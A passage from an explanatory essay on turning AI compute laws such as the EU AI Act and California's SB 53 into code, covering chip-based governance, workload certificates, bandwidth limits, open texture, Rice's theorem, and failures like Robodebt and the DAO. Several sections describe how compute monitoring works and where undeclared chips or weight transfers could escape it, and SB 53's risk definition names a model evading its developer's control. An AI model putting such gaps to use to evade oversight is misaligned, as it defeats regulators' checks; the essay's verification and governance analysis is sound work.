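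| Binding commitments | The owner accepts such a rule for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early |
| Discretionary enforcement | The chips continue above 10^26 only with a licence from an authority |
| Baseline rulesets | If a licence or the main ruleset expires, the chips still run small or pre-approved jobs |

A ruleset is the set of predicates that a chip is configured to check or enforce. California and the EU require developers to report, so checking is enough for their compute thresholds. A chip could sign a statement confirming that a total is below the threshold without revealing the total. Blocking a run would be a heavier consequence than either law attaches to crossing the threshold, and an error could interrupt a lawful run.

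In the design, authorised parties could change the number in a rule by signing an update, and chips could stop working if their owners didn't install one every few months. Baseline rulesets are harder to correct because they are meant to guarantee some use of the chip even when an authority withholds its approval. Nobody could reliably force an owner to update one, so an encoding error in it might last as long as the chip.

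David Dalrymple, who originated the idea, imagined chips that would apply an agreed ruleset on their own and send nothing to any authority. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect whether its user has malicious intentions, and researchers can't yet define many safety properties precisely enough for an automatic test. A compute limit avoids both problems, but an auditor still had to explain the incoming data for the tally above.

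### Workload certificates

A workload certificate is a signed record of what a chip did. Others use it to check an operator's declaration that a job is training or inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates three uses with different technical requirements: measuring the amount of computation, classifying the workload, and verifying details of the model or its data. A certificate could therefore support an operator's reported amount of computation without revealing what data the model was trained on.

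Certificates depend on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can prove which code it has loaded. A key inside the hardware signs a record of the software present at the start. Another key then signs the code and data that the operator loads for the job. An auditor with the full logs can confirm that they match the signatures. Someone still has to decide whether the code in the logs was doing what the operator declared, and Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to do this:

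- Auditors read the logs, which takes skilled people a long time and exposes the developer's methods.
- A program scans the code and usage data for signs of particular activities, which is more private but produces false alarms and misses.
- The developer declares each calculation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random portion to see whether the results match.
- The developer can reach the chips only through approved software, which offers no way to write a prohibited job or checks each job automatically.

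The last two come closest to a formal predicate, because the developer states the facts in a form that the program can test. But they require the developer to change its working practices, and a fixed list of calculations can't describe every model in advance. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, the data determines which parts of the model run.

Certificates for declared jobs do not rule out undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems and connects them by compute accounting, in which the operator shows that its known jobs use nearly all its capacity. A data centre with 100,000 of our example chips can perform 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 93 days at 50 per cent utilisation. If certificates account for 80,000 chips, the other 20,000 could have performed only 8 × 10^25 at that rate, too little to train a model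 above the threshold in that period. At 60 per cent, the top of the usual range, they would have reached 9.6 × 10^25, barely below the threshold. The argument therefore depends on the highest utilisation the unexplained chips could achieve. Baker and colleagues list estimating that figure as an open research problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an April review, concludes that certificates of this kind still need research and development before regulators could rely on them for AI chips. It names the H100's protected environment as the most relevant existing technology. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that a narrower certificate, which would tie each output of a finished model to the weights and input that produced it, had no production version by September.

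### Bandwidth limits

All of these designs are meant to detect whether a computation is training. Another approach is to connect the chips so that large training runs are impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection to everything else.

The method works because training and text inference send very different amounts of data between groups of chips. Suppose each group is limited to one megabyte a second. A group that generates 100,000 tokens a second for customers needs about 0.4 megabytes a second, at four bytes per token, so the limit doesn't affect it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters across several groups ordinarily requires each group to send an adjustment for every parameter. At two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes,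 which would take more than two days to send once, and training requires many such exchanges.

A single group of 128 of our example chips could still train a model by itself, but it would need about 50 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. An inspector would only have to check the cables and network equipment, without seeing code or classifying workloads. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology.

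The rule enforced would then be a bandwidth limit in megabytes per second. It would hinder some harmless work, such as a scientific simulation that needs several groups to exchange data quickly. It would also permit some training. In 93 days, one group could perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP of fine-tuning, and groups could generate training answers for another cluster because text needs little bandwidth. The limit therefore tracks large pre-training runs much better than the wider compute totals that the law counts. Engineers would also need to review it as methods of training over slow connections improve, just as legislators have to review a compute threshold.

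### Which checks last as thresholds fall

A check on a chip gives no information about chips that lack it. In *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), a taxonomy of enforcement methods, Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three tasks: keeping monitored facilities within the rules, bringing new chips into monitored facilities, and finding existing chips outside them. They then ask which task would become infeasible first if dangerous models came to need less compute.

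They expect the monitoring of known facilities to survive a falling threshold, because inspectors examine each chip wherever it is. But their confidence rests partly on a last resort, cutting the power when monitoring is inconclusive. Shutting down a facility is feasible and prevents a violation, but it would also stop every lawful job there, because it doesn't evaluate the predicate to establish whether a violation was under way.

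Tracking new chips is also practical for now, since few companies can make them. Three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI traced about 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but identified the facilities that hold only 15 per cent of them, although it looked only for large facilities.

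Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Our cluster of 25,000 chips would use about 25 megawatts and be visible. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, needs only 2,500 chips for the same 93 days, or about 2.5 megawatts. A threshold is easy to lower in code, but the lower threshold can cover runs on clusters so small that nobody can be confident of finding them all.

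### Company compute logs

Regulators can make some checks without new hardware. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten between a developer's two compute estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A developer that reported 9 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 2.5 × 10^26 would be well within that margin. Regulators can also compare electricity use. At 25 megawatts, our example run consumes about 56 gigawatt-hours.

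A more ambitious software method relies on the company's own records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (17 November 2026), Dean and Larsen propose that each AI company log every job on its chips. They aim to slow the development of more capable AI by moving compute from research to other uses, such as serving customers. In their example, research that improves capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute.

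Each log entry would record the chip-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code, datasets and links to any other jobs they started. Entries for inference would record whether the results feed into training, information our classifier lacked. The company would convert different chips to a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to label each job as improving capabilities or not, and estimate how much compute sat idle. It would publish the share of compute in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

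The disclosure would also describe a random sample of projects that the company says don't improve capabilities, for example 30, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of that compute were wrongly labelled, the chance of sampling at least one mislabelled project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. A reader could recognise it only if its description were accurate and the definition of capabilities work were clear. Dean and Larsen concede that they can't define capabilities work crisply. They count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety.

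They argue that the error could be kept to about 6 per cent with additional auditing measures, and they consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown. The estimate comes from reasoning about possible mistakes and misreporting. It assumes that the log covers all of the company's compute, including any it uses elsewhere, and that reviewers apply the definition consistently.

An error of that size may be tolerable when asking whether research takes 66 per cent of compute or 20, but it is too large for a question about a single run. Erben and colleagues mention that Meta announced it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute, it would correspond to 21,000 of those chips, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 110 days at our example's speed.

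The log would also need changes before a program could use it to check a compute threshold. It records chip-hours, so someone has to supply the chips' speed and utilisation to convert them to FLOP. The research entries, which include training runs, have no field for the model, so an auditor would have to work out from the code and the links which jobs contributed to which model. If companies added that field, a program could select one model's jobs and total their compute under both the EU's and California's counting rules.

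## Rules that cannot be evaluated

Software that totals one model's compute can apply a 10^26 threshold, but it can't apply most of the other terms in these laws. A predicate can fail to return true or false for several unrelated reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Why there is no verdict | An AI provision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The word doesn't settle the case | A general-purpose model displays "significant generality" (EU) | A decision about the word |
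| The answer depends on someone's purpose | Compute counts if the activity is "intended to enhance" capabilities (EU) | Evidence of the purpose, or a rule that ignores it |
| The answer depends on the future | A "foreseeable and material risk" of mass casualties (California) | A forecast, and a decision on how likely is likely enough |
| Nobody can supply an input | A third of the original model's compute, when its developer never published the figure (EU) | Disclosure, or a default figure |
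| The input is too imprecise | An estimate of 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 30 per cent, against a threshold of 10^25 | A better measurement |

Better instruments would help only with missing and imprecise inputs.

### Vehicles in the park

The best-known account of unclear legal words comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes are harder. Hart argues that a general word must have a "core of settled meaning", or people could not use it to state rules. Around the core lies a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard ones and lack others. Somebody has to decide whether the rule covers these, because logic shows only what follows once a person has classified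 the object as a vehicle or not.

Hart then describes a mistake that a judge might make and an encoder could make just as easily. The judge picks out three features of a standard vehicle: people normally use it on land, it can carry a person, and it can propel itself. He then treats these features as the definition in every context. Under this test, the park rule bans an electric toy car and permits bicycles and aeroplanes. A program using this test would never return "undetermined", so it would look more reliable than it is.

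The EU's definition of a general-purpose model poses the same problem, since no instrument measures "significant generality". The Commission's guidelines instead use two features, training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP would have both features, since it generates text, although it does only one job. The Commission avoids the judge's mistake by accepting that a model with both features may lack generality and that one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP may have it.

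Lon Fuller doubted that even the core was settled. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, his reply to Hart, Fuller (1958) imagined that some citizens wanted to put a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is "in perfect working order", so in ordinary speech it is a vehicle. According to Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the rule covered the truck without considering the rule's purpose. A model that used 2 × 10^26 FLOP and turned out no better than last year's raises a similar doubt about whether a rule covers it.

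Hart had already answered the broader claim that all legal questions are like the unclear ones. He wrote that the settled core is law too, and that "even if there are borderlines, there must first be lines". This is a good defence of encoding, because a program can classify the clear cases and leave the rest to a person. For example, a chatbot trained on most of the public internet has significant generality, and a model that only forecasts rainfall does not. Hart's argument is a weaker answer to Fuller, because Fuller's truck looks like a standard case, so a program would never refer it to anyone.

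### Open texture

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in 1945. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his examples. In one, someone looks into the next room and sees a cat. If the creature later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, past use of the word "cat" would not settle whether it was one. In another, chemists can define gold precisely, but the definition would be in doubt if a substance passed every chemical test for gold and also emitted a new kind of radiation.

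Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people use them inconsistently, and a more accurate rule can fix that. Shapiro and Roberts, for example, suggest agreeing that a man is tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. Legislators did much the same when they replaced "very large model" with a number of operations. But nobody can write a rule in advance for a situation that nobody has imagined, so a precise number does not remove the open texture of the words around it.

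Open texture often appears when a common assumption stops being true. Shapiro and Roberts cite "mother", which caused little trouble until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. Similarly, "trained" was clear while one company trained a model once and then released it, but became unclear when other companies began to modify and merge models after release.

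When such a case turns up, people can decide whether the word applies, give the word a second sense, or coin new terms. The Commission's guidelines do all three, for example by using "training compute" for two different totals. An encoder can prepare for new cases by recording the definition's assumptions, such as that training ended before release, and making each one an input to the program. If an assumption fails, the program returns "undetermined" instead of applying the definition.

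### Purpose

The Commission removed one question of purpose when it decided to count all parameter updates, but SB 53 still contains one. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, but under the statute, as AGORA reproduces it, giving outsiders access for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model is not deployment. If a developer gives 500 companies early access and asks for their comments, this could be a test or a product launch, and the server logs would look the same. Evidence of the purpose would be in contracts, prices and internal plans.

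When a rule depends on intent, a drafter can make it easier to evaluate by adding a test based on consequences. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system is a "safety component" if its provider intends it to perform a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its maker may care only about efficiency, but the software is a safety component because its failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. An engineer can assess that risk without knowing what the maker intended.

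### Foreseeable and material risk

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm in a certain kind of incident. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

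- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information publicly accessible in a similar form outside foundation models, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm caused in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

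An encoder has to join the conditions on the amount of harm and the kind of incident with "and". The Future of Privacy Forum's summary joins them with "or" in a single list, so a program based on it would classify a foreseeable cyberattack that hurt nobody as a catastrophic risk.

Even with the right connective, the program still needs a forecast. Investigators can count the injured after an incident, but the duty to assess the risk applies beforehand. The statute doesn't specify how probable a foreseeable risk has to be, or how large a material one is. If experts agreed that a model had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to 100 deaths in a chemical attack, they could still disagree about whether this was a catastrophic risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a stricter test that required the harm to be a "probable consequence"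 of the developer's activities. A one in a thousand chance would clearly fail that test, so that earlier wording settles more cases, mostly by excluding unlikely disasters.

SB 53 partly avoids the problem by requiring each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A program could compare a model's test score with its developer's threshold. But this would check whether the company had followed its own framework, and two companies with equally dangerous models could get different results.

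### Rice's theorem

A regulator worried about models evading control might want software that could inspect any program and determine whether it will ever send its own weights to an outside computer. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that rules this out. It applies to any property of a program's output, rather than of how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has such a property.

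If the regulator's checker existed, it could determine whether any given program will finish, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For any program P that sends nothing out, a new program can be written that runs P and then sends out the weights. The new program sends out the weights exactly when P finishes, so checking it would also determine whether P finishes.

The theorem rules out only a checker that answers correctly for every program, so it is less of an obstacle to regulation than it sounds. A checker that sometimes returns "undetermined" can be correct whenever it does answer. The Catala team's date tool works this way, proving what it can and flagging the rest for a person.

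A regulator can also restrict which programs people may run, for example by requiring every loop to repeat a fixed number of times. Every such program finishes, so the argument from P no longer works. A language model that generates answers of limited length already meets this requirement. An inspector could in principle try every input, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to try even though Rice's theorem no longer applies.

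Finally, a regulator can monitor a program while it runs. Network equipment can block an unapproved transfer of weights that it can detect, even if nobody predicted the transfer. Monitoring can show that a program has attempted a transfer, but it can't show that a program still running will never attempt one.

The theorem does not apply to compute thresholds. A developer can find out whether a job will exceed 10^26 operations by running it and counting no further than the first operation past 10^26. That is too late for a rule that requires advance notice, but if the training code has a fixed maximum number of steps, the developer can calculate an upper limit on operations before starting.

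### Evaluation with three results

A program that allows for "undetermined" needs rules for combining it with true and false. The usual ones come from the American logician Stephen Kleene:

- "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise undetermined.
- "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise undetermined.
- "Not A" is undetermined if A is.

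An undetermined input therefore doesn't always make the result undetermined. Take the EU's duty to keep technical documentation for the authorities. According to the European Commission's FAQ, it applies to providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for models that are genuinely free and open-source. The exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. For a general-purpose model, the predicate is:

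`must_document = not open_source or systemic_risk`

Suppose the provider estimates the model's training compute at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, too close to the 10^25 threshold to show whether the presumption applies. If the Commission hasn't designated the model and nobody has evaluated its capabilities, `systemic_risk` is undetermined.

| Qualifies as open-source? | Systemic risk? | Must keep documentation? |
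|---|---|---|
| No | Undetermined | True |
| Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Yes | False | False |
| Undetermined | True | True |

The open-source developer needs a more precise compute figure here, but the provider of a closed model does not, because it must keep documentation in any case.

The result can also depend on how the encoder phrased the rule. Someone might follow the structure of the law more closely and write that a provider must keep documentation if its model has systemic risk, or if it has no systemic risk and is not open-source:

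`systemic_risk or (not systemic_risk and not open_source)`

This always agrees with the shorter version when every input is true or false. But for the closed model with undetermined systemic risk, both halves are undetermined, and so is the whole, even though the law gives a clear answer.

The program can recover it by evaluating the rule twice, once with `systemic_risk` set to true and once with it set to false. Both runs return true, so the duty applies whatever the compute turns out to be. The date tool does the same with its two ways of rounding. Each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of runs, so ten unknowns would require 1,024, which is trivial for a rule of this size.

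The order of evaluation also affects how much work people have to do. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk joins its main conditions with "and", so if a model's training compute is clearly below 10^26, the definition isn't met and nobody has to forecast deaths. A good program would check the compute first, then whether the information is publicly available elsewhere, and request a forecast only if the result still depended on it.

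### Allow, block or refer

A system that acts on verdicts has to do something when the result is undetermined.

| Response | If the rule does apply | If the rule does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Allow (treat as false) | The public bears the risk the rule was meant to reduce | No harm |
| Block (treat as true) | The rule works as intended | The developer bears the cost of a lawful activity delayed or stopped |
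| Refer to a person | Depends on what happens during the wait | Depends on what happens during the wait, and the reviewer's time is lost |

Referral only postpones the decision to allow or stop an activity, which must still either continue or stop during the review. If reviewers have too many cases and no deadline, the interim arrangement becomes the rule in practice.

A model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP counts as carrying systemic risk while the Commission considers the provider's arguments to the contrary. According to the FAQ, if the Commission rejects them, the systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, so a provider that waited for the answer before complying would already be in breach. A model below the threshold that nobody has evaluated is in practice free of those duties until the Commission designates it, so the public bears the risk of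 a mistake.

The best interim arrangement depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that the rule applies, *H* the harm from wrongly allowing the activity and *D* the cost of wrongly blocking it. Blocking has the lower expected cost when

p · H > (1 − p) · D, or p > D ÷ (D + H)

If a chip-hour costs $2, stopping a run on 25,000 chips for a week costs about $8.4 million. If wrongly allowing the run to continue would cause $1 billion in damage, blocking is cheaper whenever *p* is above about 0.8 per cent. If the only harm is that a regulator receives a notification a week late, at a cost to society of $1 million, blocking is cheaper only when *p* is above about 89 per cent. These figures are invented, but a chip that always blocks on "undetermined" would be a poor way to enforce a duty to notify, even with a perfectly encoded rule.

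### Presumptions

Courts have to reach a decision even when the evidence is incomplete, so lawmakers had ways to handle undetermined cases long before computers. One is the presumption, which settles a question until someone proves otherwise. The AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP gives a program a definite answer based on compute and leaves the harder standard, whether the model really matches the most advanced ones, for the rebuttal. Technology's Legal Edge, a blog by the law firm DLA Piper, describes that standard as deliberately broad because the drafters expected it to evolve.

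The wording of such a rule affects how it should be encoded. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the Commission's working paper on general-purpose models, which proposed a rebuttable presumption at 10^22 FLOP, with the final guidelines, which have an "indicative criterion" at 10^23. An encoder can write a presumption as a rule, as in the Catala program for Article 51. An indicative criterion is only evidence for a decision that somebody still has to make, so a program should attach it to the file as a provisional answer. Treating the two as equivalent would put the burden of proof on the provider, although the Commission had dropped the wording that did so.

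Presumptions can also work in the company's favour. Developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for sifting job applications, must meet broad requirements on risk management and cybersecurity. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company following an official European standard will be presumed to meet the matching requirements. A standard can describe concrete procedures, which are easier to check than the requirements. But the presumption starts only when the EU's Official Journal publishes the standard. In May 2026, three standards were available as drafts, and the standards bodies were still preparing most of the others.

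### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that treats anyone who meets one condition as having complied with another. SB 53 has several. If California's Office of Emergency Services designates a federal law whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, a developer can declare that it will follow the federal law instead. As long as it does so, it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, but if it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates SB 53.

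The designation, the developer's declaration and any withdrawal are dated public acts, or could be, so a program can look them up. But it may be no easier to check whether the developer meets the federal standard than whether it meets the state rule. The safe harbour therefore saves companies duplicate work without necessarily making the law more computable.

Another provision protects a developer from liability for a false statement about catastrophic risk if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. This makes the rule harder to encode, because a program would need to determine what the statement's author believed as well as whether the statement was false. By contrast, a developer that publishes its transparency report inside a longer document, such as a system card, "shall be deemed in compliance". A program can confirm this by finding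 the required items in the document.

### Lists

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 mean that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches nothing on the list. The list replaces the open question of how much risk is high with the narrower question of whether a purpose matches an entry.

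Someone still has to do the matching, and the provider writes the description of the purpose. The draft guidelines limit two ways of exploiting this. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system off the list, and several connected systems count as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A program that checked each component separately would therefore miss some high-risk systems. The check would also need to be repeated when the use changes, because a company that adapts a general-purpose tool to sift CVs can take on a provider's duties.

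### Certified findings

If none of these methods removes the need for judgement, the program can take the judgement as an input, as it does with designation under the AI Act. The Commission can designate a model after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel had a chair and a vice-chair by November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The record of such a finding should contain more than a "yes". It should state who made the finding and when, for which version of the model, under which version of the law, and when it needs review. The official can sign the record digitally, so that software can confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature gives anyone who disagrees a decision by a named official to challenge, though it is not evidence that the official judged correctly.

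The encoder also has to decide what a missing finding means. The Catala program for Article 51 could safely treat a missing decision on a rebuttal as "no", but SB 53 has no such default for catastrophic risk. If nobody has assessed a frontier model, the program should return "undetermined". Recording the empty field as false would give a developer that skipped its assessment the same result as one that did the assessment and found no danger.

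## When the code and the legal text disagree

A signed finding records who made a decision and under which version of the law, but not how a court will read that law two years later. If the court's reading differs from the one in the program, the two readings give different results on the same facts. When this divergence occurs, someone has to know which result counts.

The company in the earlier example had a training compute of 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP if the total included private synthetic data and 9.8 × 10^24 if it didn't. A program based on the European Commission's guidelines includes the data and puts the company above the EU's threshold. If the company goes to court and the Court of Justice of the EU decides that such data doesn't count, the consequences depend on the program's legal status.

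| Status of the program | The company's position after the judgment |
|---|---|
| The text governs | Below the threshold, and it always was |
| The code governs | Above the threshold until the legislature changes the code |
| Both are official, with a rule for conflicts | Whatever the conflict rule provides |
| The code is a rebuttable reading | Below the threshold, because the company has rebutted the reading |

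### Which version governs

Under EU law, the legal text prevails over the code. The European Commission accepts that its guidelines give way to the Court of Justice's interpretation, and adds that each case will always need its own assessment. A program that encodes the guidelines can therefore depart from the law because the encoder misread the guidelines or because the Commission misread the AI Act.

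In some countries, the same principle is constitutional. *Comments on Cracking The Code* (Barnes, Casanovas and colleagues, 2020) responds to a draft of the OECD's proposal for an official machine version of the law. Jeffrey Barnes, who wrote the part on interpretation, sees no way to make code authoritative in Australia, because a law that stopped courts from deciding its meaning for themselves would breach the separation of powers. Even if the constitution allowed it, judges would still have to interpret the code when it conflicted with another provision, was applied to an unforeseen situation or contained a programming error.

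Diver argues more broadly that people must be able to contest the law. Someone has to interpret a written rule, so a person subject to it can argue that it means something else or doesn't fit the case. Lawyers describe a statute as "always speaking" because courts can apply its words to circumstances that arose after it passed. Diver describes inaccurate code as "never listening". He also objects to letting the people who write a program decide when a human may step in, because they would then write the rule, interpret it and control when it can be overridden.

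The argument for letting the code govern is that it removes the translation, and with it every encoding error, and that everyone gets the result the legislature tested. In the fullest version, a scenario Diver takes from Wong, the public reads only text generated from the code. Diver objects that people with access to the code would then know the real rule, while everyone else would be interpreting a text that the system ignores. Anyone wronged by a mistake in the code, like the foundling under the nationality program, would have no separate text to cite.

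In an international agreement enforced by chips, the code might come to prevail over the legal text without anyone choosing that. In one version of the design by Petrie and colleagues, changing a shared ruleset requires signatures from certain key states or a large majority of the participants. If no court had jurisdiction over the agreement, the meaning of its text would matter only when enough states agreed to sign an update.

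Mohun and Roberts want the government to publish text and code together, but they leave the code's legal status unresolved. Canada enacts its federal statutes in English and French with equal authority, and when the two versions differ, judges look for a meaning that fits both. This method won't work well with code, because code has no range of meanings; a program either adds the synthetic data or leaves it out. The law would need an explicit rule for conflicts. If the text always prevails, the code is official only in name. If people may rely on whichever version favours them, companies could rely on every bug in their favour, which is tolerable in a benefits system but not in a rule that protects the public from those companies.

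Mohun and Roberts also report McIntyre's objection that machines applying legislation as code would replace judges' evolving values with those of programmers. They answer that private translations of law into code already contain programmers' interpretations, and that an official translation would at least be open to inspection.

Barnes offers a more modest model for code drafted alongside a bill. Drafters sometimes put worked examples in statutes, and when an example conflicts with the rule, the rule prevails. Code could have the same status if members of Parliament without technical training could follow it. Its result would then stand until someone showed that the text required a different one, much like the presumption at 10^25 FLOP. The right of appeal that Mohun and Roberts list among their principles fits this model. For compute rules it is probably the best of the four models, because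 developers get predictable results and courts still make the final decision. But anyone the program is wrong about has to prove the error, and that arrangement went very badly in Australia.

### Robodebt

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid in benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the system took the person's income over a longer period from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

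Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. The system would spread that evenly over 26 fortnights, and so count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing. If she didn't supply information explaining the difference, the government would decide that she owed a debt. It collected such debts from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

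According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Louis de Koker, in the comments by Barnes and colleagues, points out that Robodebt was not rules as code. The designers' averaging rule had no basis in the statute, but the software applied it as intended, so Robodebt wasn't an encoding error in the usual sense either.

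Government lawyers had warned of this in late 2014, pointing out that the statute referred to actual fortnightly income, according to the Royal Commission report quoted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). A February 2015 briefing to ministers mentioned that the plan would need legislation, but the Cabinet proposal stated that it wouldn't and did not mention averaging. Testing the program against its specification would have revealed no error.

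The legal text took precedence over the code, so debts based only on averaging were invalid from the start, but this had no effect on the software for more than four years. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it in other people's cases.

In November 2019, the government conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that both sides agreed to court orders stating that the decision to raise her debt was wrong. The government conceded that it had also acted unlawfully in seizing her tax refund and agreed to pay her interest, which Victoria Legal Aid puts at A$92.

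A class action begun that month was settled in 2021 for A$112 million, on top of the government's promise to refund what it had collected. The Federal Court of Australia declared such a debt invalid if the government had relied solely on averaging and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady wage, so the software should have checked the assumption that income was constant.

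In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that officials had known the system was unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then made thousands of documents public, and claimants used them to allege that officials had known or been recklessly indifferent. In June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved up to A$548.5 million in further payments. The payments cover psychiatric illness, including in people close to someone whose death a Robodebt materially contributed to. On the evidence before him, the last claimants will be paid by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme stopped.

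The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Instead it has had to repay the A$751 million and agree to settlements of up to about A$660 million. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for the new compensation, compared with the 433,000 who received unlawful demands. A right to contest a program's decision helps people much less if they are poor, ill or unaware that the decision is wrong.

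### Universal credit paydates

In *Johnson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, which the Court of Appeal in London decided in June 2020, the software followed the regulations, but the regulations were flawed. Universal credit is a British benefit that the government recalculates each month, using pay data that employers send to the tax authority. Danielle Johnson and three other single mothers were paid close to the date when one monthly assessment period ended and the next began. When payday fell on a weekend or public holiday, their employers paid early, so one period included two months' wages and the next included none.

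This cost them money because the government ignores part of a working parent's earnings each month, and any unused part of this allowance doesn't carry over. In 2020 the allowance was £292 for a parent who received help with housing costs, and each further pound earned reduced the benefit by 63p. For a parent earning £800 a month whose benefit is large enough to absorb the deductions, two months with one wage each reduce it by 2 × 0.63 × (800 − 292), or £640. With both wages in one month, the reduction is 0.63 × (1,600 − 292), or £824, so she loses £184 on the same earnings.

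The High Court ruled in 2019 that the department was misreading its own regulations. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding in effect that the software applied the text correctly. The mothers won anyway, because the judges found it irrational for the minister not to have fixed such a specific and predictable problem. The government amended the regulations in November 2020 so that officials could assign a payment to a different period.

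The legal text and the code gave Johnson the same answer, so choosing between them would not have helped her. She needed a court that could judge the rule itself. A developer would be in the same position if a chip blocked them by correctly applying an absurd definition of training compute.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a public blockchain. In the spring of 2016 investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under the fund's terms, the code was the contract, and no explanation in ordinary language could add to or change it.

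On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a mistake in the order of the program's steps. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the ether before it updated the investor's balance. The attacker's own program kept requesting another withdrawal before the update, and so received the same money many times. It took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, claimed that this was a legitimate use of the contract, and the claim was hard to refute under the fund's terms.

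The attacker couldn't spend the ether at once, because the fund's code held it in a separate account for several weeks. Before that period ended, most of the people running Ethereum's software installed a version that moved the ether to an account from which investors could recover it. A minority refused and kept using the original records, and their version continues as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic.

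The investors had agreed that the code was the contract, but when it let someone empty the fund, most people concerned called it theft, so they must have been reading the code in light of a purpose that wasn't written in it. The minority who opposed reversing the transfer also had a good argument, since a majority that can rewrite the result has not really let the code govern, and no court heard the minority's case. The reversal was possible because the participants could still move the ether.

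### A chip that counts too much

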